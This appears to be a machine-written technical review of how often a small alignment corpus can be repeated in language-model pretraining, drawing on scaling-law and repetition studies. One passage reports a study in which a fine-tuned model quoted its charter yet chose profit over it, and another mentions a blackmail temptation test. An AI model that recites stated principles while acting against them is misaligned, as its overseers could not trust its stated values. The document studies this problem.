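# Repeating a small alignment corpus in pretraining: how far it can go, and when to generate new text instead

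## Why a larger share means more repetition

An alignment corpus is a body of text that developers add to a language model's training data in order to shape how the model behaves. It may hold accounts of AI systems acting well, or documents that explain the principles a developer wants its models to follow. Such text is scarce. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe safety training at the AI company Anthropic, and their sets of fictional stories about well-behaved AI held 14 million and about 30 million tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers count text.)

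Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, commonly uses hundreds of billions of tokens, and trillions for the largest models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports 15.1 trillion for its flagship, a model with 375 billion parameters. One pass over a 30-million-token corpus would make up about two millionths of that run. To make the corpus a noticeable part of training, a developer has to repeat the same documents many times or get more of them.

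### Prediction, loss and overfitting

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token at each position in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error at that position is −ln p. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The loss is the average error over many tokens.

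Loss on the training text is a poor guide, since a model can lower it by memorising. Researchers therefore measure held-out loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training; lower is better. In *Repetition Mismatch*, for instance, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles into web text and tested their models on another 131,072 tokens of the same kind of article.

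Overfitting occurs when training loss keeps falling while held-out loss levels off and then rises. Models are prone to overfitting small sources that recur often. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 million German tokens into English text for a model of 143 million parameters. In the runs where German made up a large share of the mixture, held-out loss on German fell at first and later rose.

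Midtraining follows pretraining and is shorter. It continues the same next-token prediction, usually on better or more specialised text. The K2 Team's flagship model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of its pretraining budget. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word for the final part of pretraining itself. For an alignment corpus, the practical difference between stages is their length, which determines how often a small source has to be repeated.

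### The identity

A source's share, h, is the fraction of all training tokens that come from it (many papers call this the "mixture weight"). The training budget, D, is the total number of tokens the model trains on in a stage, including repeats. U is the number of unique tokens in the source, and the repetition count, r, is the number of times the model trains on each of them.

Over the whole stage the source has to supply hD tokens. It holds only U. So the number of passes is

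r = hD / U

Sedova and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both state this relation, in other symbols.

If a single source makes up the entire training set, then h = 1 and r = D/U. Each complete pass over the data is an epoch. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on two language models, describes four epochs over about 570 billion unique tokens, for a total of 2.28 trillion training tokens. Practitioners often call a few such epochs harmless, but in a mixture, a small source can go through a hundred passes before the web text around it has completed one.

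Take an alignment corpus of 50 million tokens and give it 1% of a 500-billion-token pretraining run, about the share that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave to synthetic documents about AI. One per cent of 500 billion is 5 billion. The corpus holds 50 million, so the model trains on every document 100 times. At the same share of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage the corpus has to supply 500 million tokens, and the model trains on every document 10 times. For other sizes of corpus:

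| Unique tokens (U) | r at 1% of 500 billion tokens (pretraining) | r at 1% of 50 billion tokens (midtraining) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 million | 100 | 10 |
| 500 million | 10 | 1 |
| 5 billion | 1 | 0.1 |

All of these figures are arithmetic. No experiment stands behind them, and they carry no verdict on whether a given count helps or harms.

A count below one means the stage ends before the model has gone through the source once. At 0.1, nine tenths of the text goes unused. This is common for ordinary web text. The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) used 210 billion tokens from a pool of 2.28 trillion, about 9% of one pass.

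Passes in different stages add up, so a developer who used the 50-million-token corpus in both pretraining and midtraining would reach 110 passes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a milder case, a variant in which the model trains on every inserted reflection twice, once in each stage. Moving from pretraining to midtraining cuts repetition tenfold by cutting the total amount of alignment text tenfold, from 5 billion tokens to 500 million, so two models with the same share of alignment text can train on very different amounts of it.

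### Running the identity backwards

A developer can also fix the repetition count first and solve for the share, h = rU/D. At four passes, 50 million unique tokens fill 0.04% of the 500-billion-token run. Filling 1% at four passes requires U = hD/r, or 1.25 billion unique tokens, which is twenty-five times the size of the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, describes a mixture built in roughly this way. The team aimed for at most six passes over a run of 1 trillion tokens, and gave the smaller sources all six because it assumed they were good. Under such a rule, a source of 50 million tokens gets a share of 0.03%.

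The problem grows with the model. Researchers often describe a training budget in tokens per parameter, which is D divided by the number of parameters N. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computation, but developers now train for much longer, because a small model with long training is cheaper to run afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands. The K2 Team's 32B model, which has nearly 35 billion parameters in all and trained on 22 trillion tokens, comes to about 630. If k stands for tokens per parameter, then D = kN and

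r = hkN / U

If the share, the corpus and k stay fixed, a model ten times larger trains on each alignment document ten times as often. Training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens has the same effect. At a share of one per cent, a run of 22 trillion tokens would need 4,400 passes over the 50-million-token corpus.

A small trial run with one sixteenth of the budget, but the same corpus and share, therefore repeats the corpus one sixteenth as often, and its results are misleading unless corrected for this difference. Zhou and colleagues shrink the small source along with the budget, so that D and U fall by the same factor and r stays the same.

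The identity also explains why repetition counts from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, fix the share at 80% and the small source at 100 million tokens, so D = 125 million × r, and every extra pass lengthens the run and adds fresh web text. Zhou and colleagues vary the share to find the best mixture at a given run length, so every extra pass replaces web text. A sixteen-pass model has therefore trained twice as long as an eight-pass model in the first design, but for the same time with less web text in the second. A smaller difficulty is that Sedova and colleagues draw each training example at random, from the small source with probability h, so r is an average over the run rather than an exact count for each document.

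### Repeat, broaden or generate

Once a developer has chosen a share and a stage, they can fill the share in three ways. Repetition takes the least effort because it needs no new text. The developer keeps U fixed and accepts the resulting r.

Broadening the selection raises U by admitting documents that fit the purpose less closely. For an alignment corpus, that might mean going from texts about one developer's principles to any thoughtful writing about how an AI system should act. Sedova and colleagues tested the general idea with a quality filter on web text. The strictest filter, which kept the top 1% of documents, left only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, held-out loss was 2.33 with a broader band from the top tenth and 2.80 with the top 1%, even though the broader band's documents scored lower on quality. The test text was a sample of what the filter's designers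 had treated as good writing, so the result is about predicting that kind of text. It is only suggestive for alignment documents, because scoring slightly lower on quality is different from being slightly off the point about honesty or oversight.

Generation raises U by having a language model write new documents, either by rephrasing existing ones or by composing them from a prompt. Volume is no longer much of an obstacle. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, two thousand times what a 1% share of the 500-billion-token run requires. But the new tokens may add little, because U counts a thousand reworded versions of the same story as unique text. These are semantic duplicates, texts that differ in wording but hardly in content. A corpus can therefore have r = 1 and still repeat the same few ideas many times.

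### Four outcomes that need separate measurement

Which of these options is best depends on what the developer wants from the corpus, and experiments on repetition measure different things.

Many of these papers report loss on the small source's own domain. For example, they measure how well a model trained on some Wikipedia articles predicts other Wikipedia articles. Zhou and colleagues exclude web text from their test set because noisy text can obscure the differences between mixtures. They call a mixture optimal when a model trained on it best predicts text from the scarce source's domain.

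Loss on other text can rise even as loss on the small source falls. Each token from the small source replaces a token of generic text (the abundant, unrepeated web text that fills the rest of the mixture), and a model that uses capacity to store repeated passages may have less for everything else. A developer adding alignment text to a general-purpose model's training data would care about this effect at least as much as about loss on new alignment documents.

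Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Held-out loss does not measure it directly, because that loss is computed on passages the model never trained on. Memorising private or copyrighted text is harmful, but a developer might welcome memorisation of a short statement of principles, provided the model also learns more than the wording.

That something is behaviour, meaning what the model does when the principles apply. Kutasov and colleagues raise the worry that a model may memorise its constitution (Anthropic's document on the character and values it wants for its models) without internalising it. Their evidence is fairly encouraging. Across a set of experimental models, those that answered factual questions about the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on a test that tempts the model into blackmail. The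 comparison is confounded, though, because the models with less training text also had somewhat different documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions showed about equal knowledge of the charter's clauses and endorsed it at about the same rate. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted charter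 phrases word for word in its written reasoning but still made the profitable choice.

The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared models that were later trained on a small amount of generic chat, none of it designed to oppose the constitution, and found that knowledge and conduct improved together. When Baines and colleagues added a little opposing data, conduct changed but knowledge did not. Neither experiment isolates the effect of repetition, but together they show that testing whether a hundred passes taught a model to recite a document, or to predict others like it, is not enough to establish how the model will act.

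## Repeating a whole corpus: the four-epoch rule and its revisions

Repetition is easiest to study when a training run uses a single source and repeats every document equally often. Before 2023, most large language models made only one pass over their data. The science model Galactica was an exception, training for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. Its held-out loss kept improving, but its developers trained no comparison model on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much the repeated tokens had contributed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. Its results led to the common advice that repeating a corpus for up to about four epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text.

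### The experiments behind the rule

They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, mostly on subsets of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. For the main comparison they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. For instance, each model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 55 billion tokens in total. One made a single pass over 55 billion unique tokens, another made four passes over 14 billion, and the most extreme made 44 passes over 1.25 billion. The larger subsets contained the smaller ones, and the team reshuffled the text after each pass.

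The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and had a held-out loss 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. On an average of 19 language tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 20.9 with fresh text, 20.6 after four passes, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after 44. The difference between one pass and four is within the variation between random seeds. Runs on OSCAR, a less carefully filtered web collection, showed the same pattern.

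Repeated text therefore nearly matches fresh text for up to four passes, given the same amount of training computation. Further repetition keeps helping well beyond that. In another set of experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the corpus at 100 million tokens and increased the amount of training. A model with 146 million parameters reached its lowest held-out loss at 59 epochs, and removing duplicate text from the corpus first did not change that number. The late passes before that point each used as much computation as the first but lowered the loss much less. A developer who has no more fresh text cares mainly about whether another pass is better than stopping.

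### Effective data and its ceiling

Muennighoff and colleagues built their formula on the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model in that paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters and the third as it trains on more data. The law assumes that every token is fresh. To allow for repetition, the team replaced D with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. For r passes over U unique tokens it is

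D_eff = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R*))

The derivation starts from a simple assumption. Each time a token comes round again, it is worth a fixed fraction q of what it was worth the time before. The first pass then contributes U, the second qU, the third q²U, and so on. The exponential is a smooth approximation to this sum, with R* = q/(1 − q). A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.39, which makes q about 0.94, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. With that constant, the formula gives:

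| Passes (r) | Effective data | For 50 million unique tokens | Average value of a repeated token (fresh = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.73 U | 186 million | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7.81 U | 391 million | 0.76 |
| 40 | 15.17 U | 758 million | 0.36 |
| 100 | 16.36 U | 818 million | 0.16 |
| no limit | 16.39 U | 819 million | approaches 0 |

If every pass is worth 94% of the previous one, even infinitely many passes are worth no more than U(1 + R*) in total. Going from 40 passes to 100 takes sixty more passes of computation and adds the equivalent of 1.2 passes of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that repetition stops being worthwhile at about 16 epochs, where r − 1 equals R*. By then, one more pass is worth 37% of a pass over fresh text.

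The formula also shows why four passes seem to work about as well as fresh data. Their effective data is 93% of the same amount of fresh data, and because the fitted β is only 0.35, the 7% shortfall raises the data term by about 2.5%. The data term is itself a small part of the loss in a large run.

### Why a saturating law cannot describe rising loss

In this formula, every extra pass increases D_eff, if only slightly, and a larger D_eff always means a lower loss. The predicted loss curve can therefore flatten but never rise, whatever the fitted value of R*.

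Loss can rise when data is repeated many times, but the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues only allows it to fall. They acknowledged that the formula substantially underestimated the final loss of runs such as those with 44 epochs, where loss rose partway through training. They removed most such runs before fitting, so R* = 15.39 describes repetition before it does harm. Some of their models also showed double descent, in which loss rose at 200 epochs and fell again with more epochs.

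They argued that a developer can stop training when loss levels off, so the exact height of a later rise is unimportant. They also expected that better regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, would prevent the rise. Stopping works well for a single corpus but less well for a source that makes up 1% of a mixture, because the run has to continue for the other 99%. The developer would have to stop drawing from the small source partway through the run, and would need to know when to do so.

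### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, gave repetition a cost of its own. Their simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(rU)^β + P·(r − 1)·N/U

The third term now counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The fourth term adds a penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats. It also grows with N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model overfits a small corpus sooner. P is a constant fitted to the runs. If r = 1, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the original law.

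The team trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. Across the runs with repetition, the saturating formula explained 58% of the variation in held-out loss, the one-constant penalty explained 95%, and a four-constant version of the penalty explained 99%. In the four-constant version, the penalty grows with (r − 1) to the power 1.68, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

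With the fitted constants, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens reaches its lowest loss near eight passes. Between four and eight passes, the data term falls by 0.20 and the penalty rises by 0.10, so loss still improves. Between eight and sixteen passes, the data term falls by another 0.15 but the penalty rises by 0.35, so loss is higher at sixteen passes than at four.

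Lovelace and colleagues then let each law choose a configuration and trained it. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the Chinchilla law, which treats repeats as fresh, picked a model of 700 million parameters and ten epochs. The 2023 law picked 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The new law picked 2.2 billion parameters and only three epochs, and it won, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 and 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.)

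That result contradicts the 2023 paper's advice to favor more epochs over a larger model when using spare computation. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from someone else's C4 runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to those single-epoch runs, it explained 99%, and the advice reversed.

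Estimates of R* vary considerably. The value was 7.75 in Lovelace and colleagues' own runs and 23.8 on 158 of the 2023 runs, with the base law refitted and up to 64 epochs included. A hundred passes would be worth 8.75 passes of fresh text at the lower value and about 24 at the higher, so the 16.4 in the table above is a rough figure even for the kind of run it describes.

### Measuring the value of a repeat directly

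Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, read the value of repeated tokens off measured losses instead of a fitted law. Their main experiment used web text and five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. For each size they also trained one-pass models on different amounts of fresh text, which gave a curve of loss against data. They could then look up how much fresh text would have produced the loss of any repeated run. If that amount is U_eq, the fresh-token equivalence is

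η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η is the number of extra fresh tokens that the repeated tokens replaced, divided by the number of repeated tokens. Suppose a model makes four passes over 100 million tokens and matches a model trained once on 340 million. The 300 million repeated tokens replaced 240 million fresh ones, so η is 240/300, or 0.8.

A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text at every budget, but the value of later passes depended heavily on the budget. By eight epochs, η had fallen to zero or below in runs with 5 tokens per parameter, while at 300 tokens per parameter it was still about 0.65. A negative η means that the model would have been better if training had stopped after one pass. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a matching one-pass run ended with a negative η, which no effective-data law can represent.

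They also measured the cost of repetition against fresh text at equal computation. This excess loss followed a power law in one quantity, the same one that appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty:

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (r − 1)N/U

N here includes every parameter, and ΔL is in bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. With four passes and 20 tokens per parameter, repeats included, there are 5 unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.6, and ΔL is about 0.01. That is small enough to agree with the original finding about four epochs. Sixteen passes at the same budget leave 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, which raises z to 12 and ΔL to 0.29. At 300 tokens per parameter, sixteen passes give a z of only 0.8 and a ΔL of 0.016.

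Chai and Xiong summarised the value side with the epoch count at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

r_half ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured counts were close, at four to five for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Because η averages over all the repeats, the last pass is already worth less than half when a run reaches this count.

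D includes the repeats, so for a fixed corpus r appears on both sides of the formula. Substituting D = rU and solving gives r_half ≈ 3.7 · (U/N)^0.32. By this standard, a corpus with one unique token per parameter supports about four passes, and one with twenty supports between nine and ten. Under the 2023 formula, with R* at 15.39, repeated tokens fall to half value only after about 25 passes, whatever the budget. Part of the gap probably comes from the training recipe, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a standard form of regularisation. Their models were also small, and they measured only held-out loss.

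*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the saturating formula but lets R* vary, and fits it to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Holding R* constant made predictions for runs left out of the fit about 40% worse, which agrees with the other revisions. But in this fit R* falls as unique tokens per parameter increase, the opposite of what Chai and Xiong found. This means that repetition works best where fresh text is scarcest relative to model size.

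Chai and Xiong's explanation is that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeats by working backwards from a fitted law, which turns an error of a few thousandths in loss into a large error in effective data where the loss curve is nearly flat. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, the trend with budget disappeared. Qin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure of value absorbs any error in the fit to one-pass runs. On this point the direct measurements are more convincing. Weight decay is another possible cause, though neither paper tested it. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, while Chai and Xiong used none, and regularisation helps most when a model has little unique text per parameter.

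Qin and colleagues also extrapolate to larger models, and conclude that four epochs is the right number only for models with close to 3 billion parameters and about 20 unique tokens per parameter. The extrapolation looks too pessimistic. Their constants imply that four passes in the 8.7-billion-parameter run of 2023 were worth about 2.7 passes of fresh text. The loss would then be roughly 1% to 2% higher than with fresh text, but the measured difference was 0.5%.

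### Raising the tolerance without new text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorize the details of individual passages. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what setting works best when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Under the usual recipe, loss rose with too many epochs or too many parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter model, even though the team had tuned the number of epochs for each.

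After they also tuned weight decay, loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. This supports the guess in the 2023 paper that regularisation could stop extra parameters from doing harm. Useful repetition still had a limit, with the best results at 16 epochs for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

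Lovelace and colleagues measured the same effect through their penalty. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest compute budget they tried, the best configuration under strong weight decay was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached a perplexity of 20.3. Under the standard setting, the best was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached 23.1. In single-pass training, however, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. Weight decay normally applies to the whole model, so in a run that is 99% fresh web text, a setting chosen to limit the harm from repeating the other 1% would probably make the model worse overall.

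Ensembling means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues varied only the random starting point and the order of the data between members. They estimated that the loss of a single well-regularised model would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss. As more members were added, the ensemble's estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 when each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay, so some overfitting that hurts a single model can help an ensemble. The best recipe combined large members with many members, and the team estimated that it would match the usual recipe trained on 5.17 times as much data.

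Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues used distillation to train a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the improvement in loss. They also tried repetition and ensembling in a setting close to midtraining, continuing to train an existing model on mathematical web text. An ensemble trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion. They measured performance on mathematics, a skill covered by far more text than any alignment corpus contains.

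Changing the order of the repeats takes no extra compute. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on a billion unique tokens, presenting the same data in different orders. Making complete passes, so that each piece of text came back only after all the others, worked well. Shuffling the pieces within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Replaying each piece several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, more than the increase predicted for sixteen passes at 20 tokens per parameter. Consecutive replay gave the worst results even though it nearly closed the gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text. People often take a small gap as a sign that a model has not overfitted.

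Re-tokenising shows a model the same text split into different tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a given word the same way every time. Chai and Xiong used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the steps that join characters into longer tokens, so a word can be split differently on each pass. In their tests on models with 45 million parameters, it raised held-out loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one pass and by 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight and by 0.154 with sixteen. It therefore helps only when text is repeated many times, and it makes the text somewhat longer in tokens, which adds to the training compute. These experiments did not test whether it would help a source that is repeated many times within otherwise fresh text. If a developer applied it to everything, it would hurt learning from the fresh text.

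### What changes when only a small part of the run repeats

All of these whole-corpus experiments repeat every token in the run. The model has to learn grammar, facts and style from the same corpus as well as the content specific to it, and once it has memorised the corpus, it has nothing else to learn from. When an alignment corpus makes up only 1% of the training data, the model learns language from the other 99%, and even with a hundred passes over the alignment documents, it sees a great deal of fresh text between passes.

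These papers also measured held-out loss and, in most cases, benchmark scores, but not behaviour. Another pass over the corpus might strengthen a disposition even if it doesn't improve prediction, and their results cannot show whether it does.

The formulas are also unreliable at this scale. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained only on the 50-million-token corpus, repeated 100 times, z would be 19,800, and Chai and Xiong's power law would put the excess loss at about 800 bits per byte. Guessing every byte at random gives a loss of only 8. The law was fitted to runs of at most 16 epochs and 361 million parameters, which don't support extrapolating this far. Chai and Xiong found a different, gentler curve when only part of the data is repeated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tests that case with up to 20,000 repeats.

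## Repeating a small subset inside fresh text: the cost to the whole model

A developer who repeats an alignment corpus a hundred times during pretraining needs to know how this affects the rest of the model. Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early controlled test, reported in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). In their runs, 90% of the training tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a small sample that it saw many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the sample, so one model might see 1% of the data ten times and another might see 0.01% of it a thousand times.

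Held-out loss on ordinary text was highest at intermediate repeat counts. In the best-known result, a model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times performed only as well as a model with 400 million parameters, although 90% of its training tokens were fresh.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in this middle range a model can memorise the repeated sample, but only by using a large part of its capacity. They also found that repetition disproportionately damaged copying and induction heads. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a document has already given someone's full name, induction heads help the model complete the surname the next time the first name appears. Damage to them makes a model worse at using its context, and the average loss over all tokens can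 understate that.

The 2022 figures are hard to apply now. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones saw many more tokens per parameter than the large ones. A loss of "half the parameters" is also hard to convert into the cost of a training run.

### Damage as lost compute

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues returned to the problem in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They kept the split of 90% fresh and 10% repeated tokens, and trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They varied the training budget from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter and the repeat count from 1 to 20,000. They shuffled the repeated documents among the fresh ones and measured loss on about 150 million held-out tokens from the same collection.

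Loss again peaked at an intermediate count, between 1.0% and 4.2% above that of a model trained without repetition. To express this as wasted computation, the team fitted a curve to six models trained on fresh text only:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^−0.317

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For any model trained with repetition, the researchers could then calculate how much computation a model trained without repetition would have needed to reach the same loss.

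The largest model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. At the worst repeat count its loss was about 3.01, or 2.6% higher. More computation can't bring the loss below 2.365, so the part that training can reduce rose about 14%, from 0.56 to 0.64. Because that part shrinks slowly as computation grows, a run on fresh text would have reached 3.01 with only 67% of the operations, which means repetition wasted a third of the compute. The wasted share was 19% for the two smallest models, 21% for the next two, and 26% for the model with 153 million parameters.

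Only 10% of the computation went to repeated text. If those tokens had been useless but harmless, the loss would have been equivalent to around 10% of the compute. The damage was larger than that, so repetition also made the model learn less from its fresh text.

The percentages are less certain than the shape of the curve, because the team fitted three constants to six points and trained each configuration once. The team also treats the compute figures as point estimates. Weight decay was only 0.01, and stronger weight decay might reduce the harm, as it does when a whole corpus is repeated.

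### Where the worst count lies

The worst repeat count fell as models grew. The fitted relation is

r_peak ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^−0.96

The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token sample. The largest did worst with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens, though the peaks are broad and 100 repeats did nearly as much damage. Longer training hardly moved the peak. For a model with 800 million parameters, the formula gives 66 repeats, which is reasonably close to the 100 in the 2022 example.

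A developer with a small alignment corpus might plan to repeat a few million tokens a hundred times or so, although at a much lower share than 10%. But the formula is a poor guide for large models. It implies that a single pass would do the most harm to a model with 62 billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the trend has to break down, and offer the trend as a sign that capacity to memorise grows faster than compute.

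The parameter count N adds to the uncertainty because it includes the embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and made up most of the smaller models. Without them, the smallest model has 4.9 million parameters and the largest 169 million, a 34-fold range instead of a tenfold one. The exponent calculated from those two models then changes from about −0.96 to −0.62. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the most harmful number of repeats would be about 6 if N includes the embeddings and about 12 if it doesn't.

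### Why the middle is worst

When the repeated tokens make up a fixed share of training, a higher repeat count means fewer distinct documents. With only a few repeats, the repeated sample is large, and each document still works much like fresh text because the model has not yet learned its wording. With thousands of repeats, the sample is tiny. The largest model in the 2026 experiments trained on about 690 million repeated tokens, so 20,000 repeats would leave a sample of only about 34,000 tokens. A model can memorise that much with little of its capacity. Once it predicts those passages almost perfectly, they hardly change its parameters, and further repeats mostly waste computation. At intermediate repeat counts, the model sees the documents often enough to memorise them, and there are enough of them that doing so uses a lot of its capacity.

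Loss recovers only partly at high repeat counts. At its peak, loss was a median of 3.1% above the level without repetition, but only 1.8% above the higher of the two ends of the curve. A very small sample repeated thousands of times was still usually worse than fresh text.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, a far simpler model with no attention or induction heads. The regression predicts a number from observed features, and unobserved features that also affect the number act as noise. This noise averages out across many different examples, but copies of one example all carry the same noise. As a result, r copies have r times the weight of a single example in the fit but add r² times as much variance.

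A rough calculation with their formula shows how this produces a peak. Suppose there are 900 fresh examples, 100 observed features, and room for another 100 rows of repeated examples. The table gives the extra error that comes from fitting noise, as a fraction of the variance due to the unobserved features:

| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.11 |
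| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.12 |

Each example does more harm as the number of copies grows, until the fitted line passes almost exactly through it. After that, another copy changes almost nothing. More copies also mean fewer distinct examples, so the total harm rises and then declines.

Because a model as simple as this regression shows the same pattern, the peak alone is not evidence that repetition damages induction heads. The evidence for that comes from Hernandez and colleagues' separate measurements of copying. The regression doesn't rule out such damage either, since it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a language model.

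### Smaller numbers of repeats

Chai and Xiong tested up to 32 repeats, well short of the peak for models as small as most of theirs. In their main experiment with partial repetition, they trained models with 45 million parameters on about 805 million tokens of web pages, code or books. A share h of those tokens came from a subset that the model saw r times, and the rest was fresh text from the same source. They tried nine combinations of h and r, with three runs of each, and compared every run with one on entirely fresh text. For all three sources, all nine combinations did worse than fresh text on held-out text from the same source. In wider sweeps with models of up to 2 billion parameters, no combination beat fresh text by more than 0.0023 bits per byte, which is barely above the differences they treat as noise.

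The excess loss in the main experiment followed

ΔL ∝ h^1.63 · z^0.53, where z = (r − 1)N/U

This is the z of their whole-corpus experiments, except that U now counts only the unique tokens in the repeated subset. The exponent of 1.63 makes the share look more important than it is, because h also affects z. A subset with share h and repeat count r holds hD/r unique tokens, and substituting this for U gives

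ΔL ∝ h^1.10 · [r(r − 1)]^0.53 · (N/D)^0.53

For a given number of tokens per parameter, the damage to the model is therefore nearly proportional to the share and, beyond the first few passes, to the repeat count. A cruder fit to the wider sweeps gives almost the same result, with damage growing as (hr)^1.06. If the corpus and the training budget are fixed, halving the share also halves the number of repeats, and the damage falls more than fourfold.

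Repetition did less harm when mixed with fresh text than the whole-corpus results suggest. Chai and Xiong multiplied their whole-corpus formula by the repeated share, and the result overestimated the measured harm about fourfold.

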